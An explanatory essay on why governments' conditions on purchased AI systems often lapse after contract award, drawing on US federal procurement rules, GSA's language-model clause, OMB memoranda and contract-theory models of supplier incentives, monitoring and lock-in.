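# Why procurement-stage conditions on AI often fail after the contract is signed

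## How governments attach conditions to the AI they buy

Governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers through public procurement, and they also use this process to set rules. For example, a city buying software that screens benefit claims can refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to test it for errors. It can also forbid its own staff to reject a claim based only on the software's output. These requirements are procurement conditions, which a supplier or agency must meet because the government is buying something. A privacy law, by contrast, applies to everyone, whether or not they sell to the government.

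Governments do most of their work on AI purchase conditions before the contract is signed. A purchase may have to pass a pre-acquisition review, meaning an assessment and an approval, and lawyers then settle the terms. Post-award oversight, meaning checks that the supplier and the agency keep to the conditions after signing, is often limited. Officials, auditors and researchers have documented some conditions that lapsed once a system was running and others that held.

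### The three phases of a purchase

The usual terms for the stages of a government purchase come from US federal practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides a contract into three phases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In the pre-award phase, an agency identifies its needs, plans the purchase and writes the solicitation, the document that invites offers. In the award phase, it evaluates the offers, negotiates the price and picks a supplier. In the post-award phase, it oversees the supplier's performance, handles routine administration and closes out the contract. City purchases follow much the same steps. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, an agency identifies a need, may publish a request for proposals, and signs with the winning bidder after a closing date. Sometimes the agency buys from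 one firm without a competition, which is called a "sole-source" purchase.

Agencies can also acquire AI without a new contract written for it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help draft disaster-planning documents and could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it ordered from an existing one. That limited the AI terms it could include, and officials told GAO that they could not require the supplier to test the tool after award. In another of GAO's cases, a supplier of maintenance-tracking software added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. GAO chose its thirteen purchases for variety, so these cases don't show how common such routes are. At state level, the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, describes AI features arriving through renewals of older technology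 contracts. In purchases like these, agencies may never have an occasion to write conditions for the AI.

Only contracting officers may sign, administer or end a federal contract on the government's behalf, and they must ensure that suppliers comply with its terms. These rules are in Part 1 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for most federal buying). Contracting officers do not need to know much about AI. Part 46 makes the office that wants the system responsible for prescribing its inspection and testing, and contracting officers can ask specialists for advice.

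A contracting officer's representative, a certified government employee, does much of the monitoring. The representative follows the technical work and keeps a file on it but cannot change the price, the quality or any other term of the contract. The contracting officer must appoint one for every type of contract except firm-fixed-price contracts, where the appointment is optional. That exception covers a good deal of AI. Agencies in GAO's sample used firm-fixed-price contracts to buy licences for commercial systems, including facial matching software for checking travellers at airports. The contracting officer can also pass the work to a contract administration office, whose duties under Part 42 of the *FAR Overhaul* include checking safety requirements and making sure that reports arrive on time. The office may decline in writing if it lacks the resources.

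*52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) sets the standard terms for commercial products and services, and it gives contracting officers real powers when a supplier breaches a contract. The government may test what the supplier delivers, require the supplier to repair or redo faulty work at no extra charge, and seek a price cut if that fails. It may end the contract for cause if the supplier fails to comply with any term. It may also end the contract for convenience, without a breach, as long as it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. However, changing the terms requires written agreement from both sides, so the government has to buy or bargain for any condition that was forgotten at signature.

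### Kinds of condition, and whom they bind

Governments attach conditions to the AI they buy through pre-acquisition reviews, contract clauses, use policies and reporting duties. In a pre-acquisition review, which comes first, the agency explains what the system is for and what could go wrong, and someone approves or refuses the acquisition. Some US cities have surveillance ordinances, local laws that require public review and approval before a city agency acquires surveillance technology, and usually regular reports afterwards. A contract clause is a term the supplier signs. A use policy is the approved document that says how an agency may use a technology and its data. A reporting duty requires someone to provide information later, such as a yearly account of how the agency used a system or prompt notice of a fault.

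Contract clauses mostly bind suppliers. One current example is a clause on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts for others to order from. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists the main terms: a supplier must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, it must pass the terms on to subcontractors that handle government data, and the clause overrides the supplier's own terms of service where they conflict. Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also run its own tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.

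A use policy binds the buyer. If a police employee searches a database for a forbidden purpose, the supplier has usually broken no promise, so the contracting officer has nobody to penalise. Any correction has to come from the agency's managers or from a body above them, such as a city council, an inspector general or a court. Reviews also bind the buyer, because the agency must wait for approval. A supplier's promises during a review usually bind it only if someone copies them into the contract. Reporting duties can bind either the buyer or the supplier.

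### The case for purchasing as a lever

The case for governing AI through purchasing starts with the government's size as a customer. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that the US government can make compliance a condition of winning its contracts. It says the government's cybersecurity framework has become the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide because the government buys from so many top companies. Members of Congress and industry leaders have cited that history as a model for AI. The Carnegie Endowment applies the same argument to California, which has a $310.8 billion budget, and to smaller buyers that band together. Members of the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, use the same standard clauses, so a supplier that wants their business has a reason to meet those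 terms.

Contracts are also quick. Kim and Kesari call contract language a relatively low-friction tool that can bring concrete benefits without new AI legislation, which is hard to pass in the states. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), in a discussion of federal grants, summarises the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's argument that officials can fit contract restrictions to each tool, whereas statutes have to be general. It also summarises Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger's view that officials make policy when they choose machine learning tools, and should use the procurement process to do it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites the defence supplement to the federal procurement rules as an example of standards spreading through a market. The supplement's strict requirements decide who can compete and, according to the paper, have also pushed suppliers toward better quality.

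California's $310.8 billion state budget overstates its influence over AI suppliers, because most of that money does not go to software suppliers. Kim and Kesari put the median state contract at about $1 million, in a set of more than 600 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center collected, and a contract of that size gives a buyer little leverage over a large technology company. Buyers also seldom use the leverage they have. In the state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari analysed from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. Cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt its terms without rerunning the competition, spreads weak clauses as easily as strong ones. A "de facto standard" is one that has been widely adopted, which does not show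 that suppliers kept to the cybersecurity clauses in their contracts. CSET itself lists verification and workforce training among the difficulties.

### The five enforcement steps

Getting a supplier or an agency to accept a condition is the start. Enforcing it afterwards takes five steps:

1. Someone puts the condition in binding words.
2. The government assigns someone to check it.
3. The checker can get the information.
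4. Breaches reach a person with power.
5. That person uses a remedy.

A city council might, for example, approve the purchase of fifty licence plate readers, which are cameras that record passing number plates in a searchable database. As a condition of approval, it might require the data to be deleted after seven days and bar the police from sharing them with other agencies.

The promise is harder to word than it looks because its two halves belong in different documents. The supplier hosts the database and has to delete the plates, so the deletion rule belongs in the contract. The police control sharing, because in this system a police administrator opens the database to another force by changing a setting, so the sharing rule belongs in the department's use policy. Suppose the council's resolution mentions both rules, but the contract follows the supplier's standard form, which allows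 thirty days' storage. The supplier can then keep every plate for thirty days without breaching the contract.

Someone then has to check that the supplier meets the conditions. The purchasing office pays the invoices and assumes that the police are checking, while the sergeant who runs the cameras assumes that purchasing is. Even if the city names an analyst to check, she needs the deletion records and the search log, which are on the supplier's servers. Unless the contract gives her a right to them, she can only ask. The supplier may send her a letter saying that the system deletes data on schedule. This is self-attestation, a supplier's own statement with no outside check.

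If she gets the logs and finds plate records that are five weeks old and a run of searches by the neighbouring county, she tells the sergeant. He has no authority over the contract, and he likes having access to the county's cameras in return. Her finding has an effect only if it reaches the official who manages the contract and, for the sharing, the police chief or the council. They can demand a fix, withhold payment, suspend the cameras or end the contract. But by now detectives use the system every day, and replacing it would mean taking down fifty cameras, running a new competition and going months without coverage. The money, time and disruption involved in replacing a supplier are called the switching cost, and they give the buyer a strong reason to do no more than send a polite email.

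A process can fail more often than not even when each of its steps usually works. If each of the five steps succeeded in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would succeed in about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real steps are not independent, since a city that names a checker probably also bargains for the logs, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

Some proposed contract terms cover several steps at once. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes clauses for every contract for AI in public space. They would give the city and independent reviewers access to logs and past records, and would name the office with authority to pause the system, require a correction or end its use. The clauses in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) add retention terms, limits on secondary use, and triggers for pausing a system or rolling back an update. The invented city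 could use nearly all of these terms, but it would still have to pay for the analyst's hours and find a chief willing to turn the cameras off.

### Why AI strains the model

Many government purchasing rules suit things that are finished when they arrive. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* places the government's quality checks mainly before acceptance, when the government takes ownership of goods or approves a service. For commercial services, it must rely on the supplier to do all the testing needed before then. Its rights narrow after acceptance. Under the standard commercial terms, it must act on a defect within a reasonable time of when it found or should have found it, and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. This is sensible for a truck, which an inspector can drive before signing for it and the government can send back if the gearbox fails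 in the first month.

Agencies often buy AI as a continuing service. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, and most of the software licences covered programs that the supplier provides on an ongoing basis. Developers keep updating their models, so the system a city tested in March may differ from the one its staff use in September. The rule about an item's changed condition is hard to apply to a product that its maker alters every few months. Some of the state contracts that Kim and Kesari studied run for a decade or more, long enough for many updates.

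Reliability can also decline over time without any change to the software, because data or conditions change. This is called model drift. If the invented city's state issues a new number plate design, cameras that learned to read the old one may start to misread plates, a problem the police could not have detected with a test before purchase. GAO concludes that AI needs ongoing assessment, which it calls "conceptually different" from acquiring products. Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in its sample told GAO that the quality of a supplier's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) warns that many of AI's risks and benefits appear only while the contract is being carried out.

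GSA has tried to adapt with a clause that, Will reports, requires a supplier to tell the government within seven days of any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. The supplier initially decides what counts as material, so the government learns only what the supplier chooses to report unless it uses its own right to test. The clause applies to existing contracts only if the contracting officer decides to add it.

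### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all five steps. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write and enforce agreements, explains why a buyer might tolerate a breach and predicts when, but it doesn't measure how often breaches happen. The texts of rules and clauses show what each side owes and whether anyone is assigned to check, though officials may not carry out a written duty. Interviews reveal motives that no document records, but the samples are small and officials are describing their own conduct.

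Audits under surveillance ordinances compare what an agency did with what it promised, but only in places that have such a law and an auditor to apply it. The search logs of licence plate readers are the closest to a direct record of conduct because they list each search, though they can still mislead because the person searching supplies the stated reason. Statistical studies of thousands of contracts can estimate whether closer oversight improves performance or, as some economists argue, harms it. Most of those contracts are not for AI. US cybersecurity clauses provide a long record of a government trying to hold suppliers to technical conditions, though it is easier to check that a password policy exists than that a model treats people fairly. The governments that kept checking after purchase show that conditions can hold, but they are few and chose to check, so their success is weak evidence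 of what would happen if every buyer had to.

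## What contract theory predicts about enforcement

Economists who study contracts ask when a supplier will find its promises to a government worth keeping, and what the government will do if the supplier breaks them. They developed the main theories for prisons, cable television and the US Congress, well before anyone was buying AI, but the theories suggest reasons for failure at each of the five enforcement steps. Most of those reasons apply even when everyone involved is honest and competent.

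### Quality that a contract cannot fully specify

An incomplete contract leaves some future situations uncovered. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government buying a service under such a contract. The government and a private contractor agree on a basic service at a fixed price. The contractor can then put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or into raising quality, which usually costs more. Neither change breaches the contract, because its terms are too vague to cover it. Both parties can see how quality has changed, but neither could prove it to a court.

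Effort *e* spent on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. The two parties together do best when the last dollar of effort brings in a dollar of net benefit, so that c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the lost quality, so it cuts costs further, until c′(e) = 1. It also does too little to raise quality, because it has to negotiate a higher price for any improvement and in the model gets only half the gain.

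Suppose a supplier of benefit-screening software can spend $30,000 on automating its error checks and save $50,000 in wages, but the extra mistakes will cost the city $35,000. The two sides together lose $15,000, but the supplier gains $20,000, so it goes ahead. If the contract requires only "regular" error checks, this is not a breach.

How much this matters depends on what the government is buying. Hart and colleagues argue that contracts work fairly well for weapons, because the buyer can set precise performance requirements and test against them. Prisons are harder to contract for. The accreditation standard they examined allows guards to use force only when it is justifiable and "as a last resort", and a contract can hardly define every situation in which that is true. Conditions on AI include both types. A rule that a database must delete number plates after seven days resembles a weapons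 specification, while a rule that software must treat claimants fairly is closer to the rule on force.

Precise wording doesn't guarantee enforcement either. In the 1990s a company called ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), having won the contract with a bid well below its rival's. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but the company found it could comply by hiring people who had guarded goods in warehouses, and it broke the contract's training requirement outright. It also told its guards not to share information with the INS officials on site, and once encouraged the INS to reassign an officer who had complained. A riot broke out in June 1995. The INS failed to respond to explicit violations, and Hart and colleagues conclude from the agency's own report that it did not do what it could to enforce the contract.

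That is one notorious case, and Hart and colleagues say they had no systematic evidence on whether private prisons cut quality. Their main model also assumes an official who acts purely for the public. They then consider politicians who take bribes or favour interest groups, and a footnote adds that lazy or unmotivated politicians may write bad contracts, fail to supervise contractors and fail to enforce important terms.

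### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Even if a city writes its conditions down and assigns someone to check them, some will be far easier to check than others, and the supplier will know which. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. In the simplest version, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided among tasks, and so spends each hour on whichever task pays more. If the employer pays for one task and cannot measure the other, the worker puts no effort into the unmeasured task.

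An employer in that position may do better to pay a flat wage. A worker who doesn't mind a certain amount of work will do that much without a bonus and, with no bonus favoring one task over another, will divide it as the employer asks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* can therefore explain fixed wages even where employers have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

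An AI contract usually has some terms that a clerk can check, such as the hours a system was available, the date a report arrived, or whether the supplier has a written policy on bias. It may also have terms that take weeks of skilled work to check, such as whether the error rate is still the same for older claimants. If the city deducts money for late reports, the model implies that a supplier with a fixed number of staff will shift them toward writing reports. Stricter enforcement of the terms that are easy to check can therefore make the other terms lapse sooner.

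The prison standards show that compliance checks can miss what the buyer wants. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and Hart and colleagues found that they typically required written rules on a subject without specifying what the rules should contain. An inspector could confirm that the rules existed, but not that they were adequate. Numbers that seem to measure outcomes can also mislead. When Tennessee compared three prisons, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at the two public ones. The state played down the gap because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. If so, the prison with the fullest records looked the most dangerous. A supplier that carefully logs every AI error also risks looking worse than one that keeps poorer records.

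### Patrols and alarms

Checking takes time, so overseers look for ways to have others do it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named the two main ways Congress oversees federal agencies, and political scientists still use their terms. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems through routine inspection, such as reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and waits for them to do so. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because others pay for the monitoring and legislators can take credit for fixing problems that voters care about. On this view, overseers who seem inactive may still be overseeing well.

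The argument depends on the alarms working. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list what Congress has to supply: access to information, the legal right to challenge decisions in court, and help for people in acting together. Surveillance and scoring systems make all of these hard to supply. A driver whose plate the police have searched gets no notice of it. A claimant who loses a benefit gets a letter that may not mention that software ranked the claim. To complain about a breach, a person has to know that the system and the condition exist, and that the system's owner or user broke the condition in her case. Some breaches have no victim who could notice. If a supplier keeps plate records for thirty days instead of seven, nothing happens to most of the drivers. Bias is also hard to see from one case, because a wrong refusal looks like an ordinary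 mistake until someone compares thousands of decisions.

Some failures still draw complaints. If armed officers stop a driver because a camera misread her plate, she knows that something went wrong. Staff who use a system every day see its errors, though they may have reasons to keep quiet. A firm that lost the bidding has a strong motive to report the winner's failures but rarely has access to the system after the award. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a condition is being met.

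Complaints and reports also have to be believable. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, examine when an overseer can learn from someone else's report. Four things help: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will verify the report, shared interests between the reporter and the overseer, and an action by an informed party that requires some sacrifice and so reveals what it knows. One or two of these are sometimes enough, but with none the overseer learns nothing. If it also lacks the resources to inspect directly, it effectively gives up control of any task it delegates.

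Self-attestation does badly on this test. The supplier wants to be paid, so its interests differ from the buyer's, and signing a letter takes almost no effort. A penalty for false statements deters only in proportion to the chance that someone checks. If that chance is zero, honest and dishonest suppliers will send the same letter. Lupia and McCubbins are optimistic about Congress, which has staff, hearings and rival interest groups eager to contradict each other. A city with one part-time analyst has far fewer ways to check a supplier's claims.

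### How much detection it takes to deter a breach

Lupia and McCubbins model the deterrent against lying as the product of the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing one who is caught, and the size of the penalty. The same calculation applies to a supplier deciding whether to comply with a contract condition.

Suppose a city requires monthly accuracy tests on a benefit-screening system, and the tests cost the supplier $60,000 a year. If the supplier cares only about money, it will comply only if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least $60,000. If the contract lets the city deduct $50,000 for a year's breach, the supplier saves $10,000 by skipping the tests even when it is certain to be caught, so hiring more inspectors would not make it comply.

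Losing the contract is a much larger threat. If the contract is worth $500,000 to the supplier, it will comply once the chance of detection reaches 12%, because 0.12 × $500,000 = $60,000. A decent random audit might catch breaches that often. But the 12% assumes that the city always terminates when it finds a breach, and that the whole $500,000 is still at stake. If the $500,000 is spread over five years at $100,000 a year, the threat shrinks as the contract runs down.

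| What the supplier expects | Loss if the city acts | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A payment deduction | $50,000 | Even certainty is too little |
| Termination every time, with five years left | $500,000 | 12% |
| Termination one time in four, with five years left | $500,000 | 48% |
| Termination every time, with one year left | $100,000 | 60% |

Real suppliers are less calculating than this. Whatever the penalty, some would run the tests out of professional pride and others would neglect them through disorganization. The example still shows which quantity is too small in each case. A buyer in the first row's situation needs a bigger deduction, and one in the third row's needs to be more willing to act.

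### Lock-in, and when the threat to terminate is empty

Whether the city would terminate the contract depends on its own costs. Suppose replacing the system would cost the city $800,000, and removing the non-compliant supplier would avoid harm worth $300,000. Termination would leave the city $500,000 worse off, so it will not terminate. A supplier that can work this out treats the chance of termination as zero, so the city could have perfect logs and a full-time analyst and still get no accuracy tests. The city would make the deduction in this example, since doing so saves it money, but the deduction is too small to change the supplier's behavior.

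Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains how buyers get into this position. Some investments lose much of their value when moved to another use or partner. A city that buys a screening system connects it to its records, rewrites its procedures around it and trains its staff on it, and almost none of that transfers to a rival product. The city also becomes more dependent on the product during the contract, as staff learn by using it. Many firms may have competed at the start, but by then the city is dealing with one supplier that it cannot easily leave. Williamson's earlier book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), calls this shift "the fundamental transformation". The buyer has the most bargaining power before signing, when it knows least about how the system will behave.

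Lock-in usually affects both sides, since the supplier may also have spent money on this customer. In the example, each side would lose $500,000 from a termination, which gives the city some room to bargain. The supplier cannot see the city's accounts, so it may not know that the threat to terminate is empty. A newspaper report about wrongly refused claims could raise the value of the harm avoided from $300,000 to well over $800,000 in a week, and some US cities have cancelled licence plate camera contracts. A supplier may comply simply because it fears such a report.

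Officials' own interests tend to weigh against termination, because their department bears the disruption of replacing the system, while the harm of keeping it falls on the residents the system misjudges. If that harm were worth $900,000 and replacement cost $800,000, termination would be right for the city as a whole. But a department that counted only a third of the harm would compare $300,000 with $800,000 and keep the system.

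By Williamson's test, an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would be better even after the cost of switching to it. The city that tolerates the breach in the original example may therefore be making the right choice at the time, rather than showing a failure of will. Its mistake was signing the contract without securing a usable remedy. A deduction of $120,000 would have deterred the supplier at a 50% chance of detection, and the city would have lost nothing by imposing it. The city could also have made itself less dependent on the supplier. Williamson notes that buyers can choose designs that do this, usually with some loss of performance. For AI, that might mean using a standard data format or forgoing a feature that only one firm offers.

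### What changes at renewal

Leaving a supplier costs less when the contract expires. Suppose the $800,000 consists of $350,000 for a rushed competition and months without a system, $200,000 for a legal dispute with the old supplier, and $250,000 for moving data and retraining staff. At a planned expiry, the city can run the competition in advance and has no termination to litigate, which leaves only the $250,000. That is less than the $300,000 of harm avoided, so the city would be better off changing supplier, and the supplier should expect it to.

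The prospect of renewal also strengthens a supplier's weak incentive to comply in the final year. A supplier with one year left has $100,000 to lose. If it also hopes for another five-year term worth $500,000, it has $600,000 to lose, and the chance of detection needed to make it comply falls from 60% to 10%. This only works if the city records breaches when it notices them and considers them when awarding the next contract.

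Renewal does not remove lock-in, though. In Williamson's lecture, there are still few realistic bidders at the renewal date. His earlier article *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) examined the same difficulty in cable television. Cities could auction the right to run a cable network, but at the next auction the incumbent already had the cables and the experience. The invented example also depends on a narrow margin. If moving the data cost $350,000 instead of $250,000, the threat would not be credible at renewal either. Many agencies also extend contracts without running a competition, which gives up the advantage.

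### Reputation as a substitute for penalties

Most contracts don't end in fines or lawsuits, and most suppliers do most of what they promised. Williamson accepts this, and expects most people to do what they say most of the time without calculating whether it pays. He also borrows from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn the idea that a contract is a rough framework, which the parties rarely consult while things go well and fall back on when they don't. Repeated dealing can sustain compliance without penalties, because the supplier wants to keep the relationship or attract other customers.

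The reply is strongest where a supplier sells to many governments. Suppose a known breach would cost the supplier in the example two future contracts with other cities, each worth $500,000. It would then comply at a 6% chance of detection, even if its present customer would never terminate. The other cities haven't bought the system, so they have no switching cost and can refuse it without losing anything. Damage to the supplier's reputation is therefore a credible threat even when the present customer is locked in.

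But for reputation to enforce a condition, someone must detect the breach, so checking is still necessary. Other buyers must hear about it, and a city that settles a problem quietly, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, leaves them uninformed. Those buyers must care about the condition, be free to hold a supplier's record against it, and have an acceptable alternative. The supplier must also expect enough future business for the long-run profit from compliance to exceed what it saves by cheating now, which is doubtful for a start-up about to run out of money or a firm leaving the market. Williamson adds that goodwill is least reliable when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. A sudden fall in a model's accuracy that would be very expensive to fix is one such event.

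Reputation with customers also does little to enforce conditions that bind the buyer. A police department has no sales to lose if it ignores its use policy. The department may even be a better customer for the supplier if it uses the system more widely than the council allowed.

### Predictions that evidence could test

The theories make claims about conduct that records, audits and statistics could bear out or contradict.

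1. Suppliers and agencies will keep conditions that a checker can verify from a document or a counter, such as filing a report on time, more often than conditions that need judgement, such as fair treatment. If both kinds lapse equally often, measurement is not the main problem.

2. Buyers will seldom terminate a system that is woven into daily work, even after they have confirmed a breach, and will act more often at renewal or when a replacement is cheap. Frequent mid-contract terminations of hard-to-replace systems would count against the lock-in account.

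3. Where nobody inspects routinely, auditors and others who obtain the records will find breaches that had drawn no complaints. The alarm theory would look better if complaints had already flagged most of what the auditors found.

4. More checking will improve compliance only where the checker's findings can lead to a remedy that the buyer is willing to use, or can reach other buyers. Economists have measured the effects of courts, purchasing staff and oversight on ordinary government contracts. If monitoring helps just as much where buyers have no usable remedy and breaches stay private, then professional pride or habit is doing more of the work than these models allow.

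## What federal rules and contract clauses require after award

US federal agencies buy AI under two sets of written requirements. Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, bind the agencies, and contract clauses bind the suppliers. If contract theory is right, neither will have much effect after signature unless someone is responsible for checking compliance and the buyer has a remedy it is willing to use.

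### The White House memoranda

The Biden administration issued the first two memoranda. M-24-10, of March 2024, covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess and test such a system before using it, review it at least once a year, and stop using it if it did not comply. M-24-18, issued that autumn, extended the approach to purchasing and applied to solicitations from March 23, 2025. The Trump administration replaced both memoranda on April 3, 2025, eleven days after the purchasing rules began to apply to new solicitations.

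M-25-21, which replaced the earlier memo on AI use, kept much of its substance. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or similar interests. The invented city's benefit-screening software would count if a federal agency ran it and staff refused claims mainly because of its ranking. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. During use, the agency must monitor its performance, look for harmful effects, train the operators, keep a human able to intervene and give people a way to contest decisions. Monitoring includes periodic human review, but the agency chooses how often.

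If a system falls short of these practices, the agency must stop using it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the supplier breached anything, so this remedy is stronger than many contracts offer. But the agency has to enforce it on itself, because the officials who decide whether a system counts as high-impact, and whether the testing was good enough, work for the agency that wants the system. Each agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, can also waive a practice in writing if meeting it would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

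Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact systems met the practices. After that they had to be ready to report to OMB through the yearly inventory of AI uses, an accountability review or a specific request. M-25-21 does not require an outside audit of the documentation, and OMB may choose not to ask for it, so the process is close to self-attestation by the agency that bought the system. An outsider would have trouble telling an agency that had tested its systems thoroughly from one that had documented little.

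M-25-22, the replacement memo on purchasing, sets out what agencies should put in their contracts. It applies to solicitations issued 180 days or more after April 3, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. A supplier may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against lock-in, for example by negotiating for portable data and clear pricing. For high-impact AI, the contract has to let the agency carry out its testing and monitoring duties. M-25-22 also addresses notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Such notice would have helped the agency in GAO's sample whose maintenance software acquired a chatbot.

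These requirements bind a supplier only once a contracting officer writes them into a contract. M-25-22 also excludes national security systems and AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The second exclusion is sensible for spell-checkers, but it also covers some products through which agencies acquire AI without buying it separately.

In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two "unbiased AI principles" for large language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts for language models must make compliance with the principles a condition of eligibility and payment, and agencies must amend existing contracts where practicable. Suppliers must provide documents such as their acceptable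 use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

M-26-04 goes further than M-25-22 on remedies, because the executive order makes a supplier pay the cost of removing its model if the agency terminates for a breach of the principles. But compliance with the principles is very hard to check, since two honest reviewers could disagree about whether an answer is neutral, and the supplier could reasonably dispute either view. Hart and colleagues' analysis suggests that such a condition will be hard to enforce by contract, whatever the penalty.

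### GSA's clause, from draft to contract term

GSA has drafted standard contract language covering part of this. Holland & Knight (2026) trace the first draft to January 2026. GSA published a much-discussed version on March 6 and a reworked one in the Federal Register on June 17. The March version was issued through a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that this bypassed the traditional public notice-and-comment process and left little time to respond. In June GSA sought comments more formally, but left open whether it would use a formal rule or a deviation.

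GSA chose to issue the clause as a class deviation, which is a departure from the standard regulation that an agency adopts for a whole group of contracts ahead of formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will describes the deviation as essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rule. Later GSA leadership could withdraw the clause as quickly as GSA adopted it.

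#### Scope and precedence

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" generally. It also required suppliers to disclose any AI they used to perform the contract and barred them from using foreign systems. The final clause is much narrower. It applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

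The clause would not cover systems that contain no language model, which include much of the AI that worries people most. Examples are licence plate readers, statistical models that rank benefit claims, and the facial matching software that agencies in GAO's sample bought for airports. For these systems, an agency has to rely on the standard commercial terms and whatever its own staff negotiate.

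Where the clause does apply, it takes precedence over a supplier's own terms, including "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by pressing a button. This matters for software because a supplier can publish new online terms halfway through a contract, and an employee who clicks "accept" is unlikely to have read them or to have the authority to change the contract. The same rule lets the government displace a supplier's safety restrictions, but only if the clause contains a term that conflicts with them.

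#### Subcontractors and notices

Suppliers often sell a product built on another company's model, so the clause has to cover more than the company that signs. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the signing supplier must pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model processing government data. The supplier must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee them, and it remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It shows compliance through the passed-on terms, statements from its subcontractors and records of its vetting.

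Those are mostly self-attestations passed along by another company. The model's developer assures the software company that it complies, and the software company assures the contracting officer. The officer learns little from this unless somebody checks.

The March draft required suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours and give daily updates until they were resolved. The final clause applies the 72-hour limit to material violations of the clause. Extending prompt notice beyond security incidents is useful because a buyer might otherwise not hear of a breach for years, but the supplier has to notice its own violation and judge it material. Suppliers must also report material changes to the model within seven days, but they again judge what is material, so a supplier that honestly considers its update minor could stay silent without breaking the rule.

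#### Who checks, and what they can do

If a supplier stays silent, the government's best protection is its right to test the model. It may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The March draft let it test the system at any time, in the form government users had, and required the supplier to provide the tools. This suits AI far better than a single inspection at delivery, because an agency could run the same questions every month and notice if the results got worse.

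The clause gives the government a right to test but doesn't require any particular official to do it. The contracting officer, who receives the notices, may know little about language models and may have no representative to help. An agency that wants monthly tests still has to find someone to write the questions, read the results and decide when a fall in accuracy is serious.

The remedies are stronger than the provisions for checking. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, while the final text allows suspension at any time. An official who suspects a fault can therefore act before proving it. Suspension is a smaller step than termination, but staff lose the tool while it lasts, and a department that depends on it will be disrupted within hours.

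Termination for cause costs more, and the supplier's share is capped. Will reports that GSA limited the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. If an agency placed a $1 million order and later found that removing the system would cost $800,000, the supplier would pay at most $250,000 and the agency at least $550,000. If termination would avoid only $300,000 of harm, the agency would be better off keeping the system, and the supplier could guess this. If the supplier owed the full removal cost, the agency would lose nothing by terminating.

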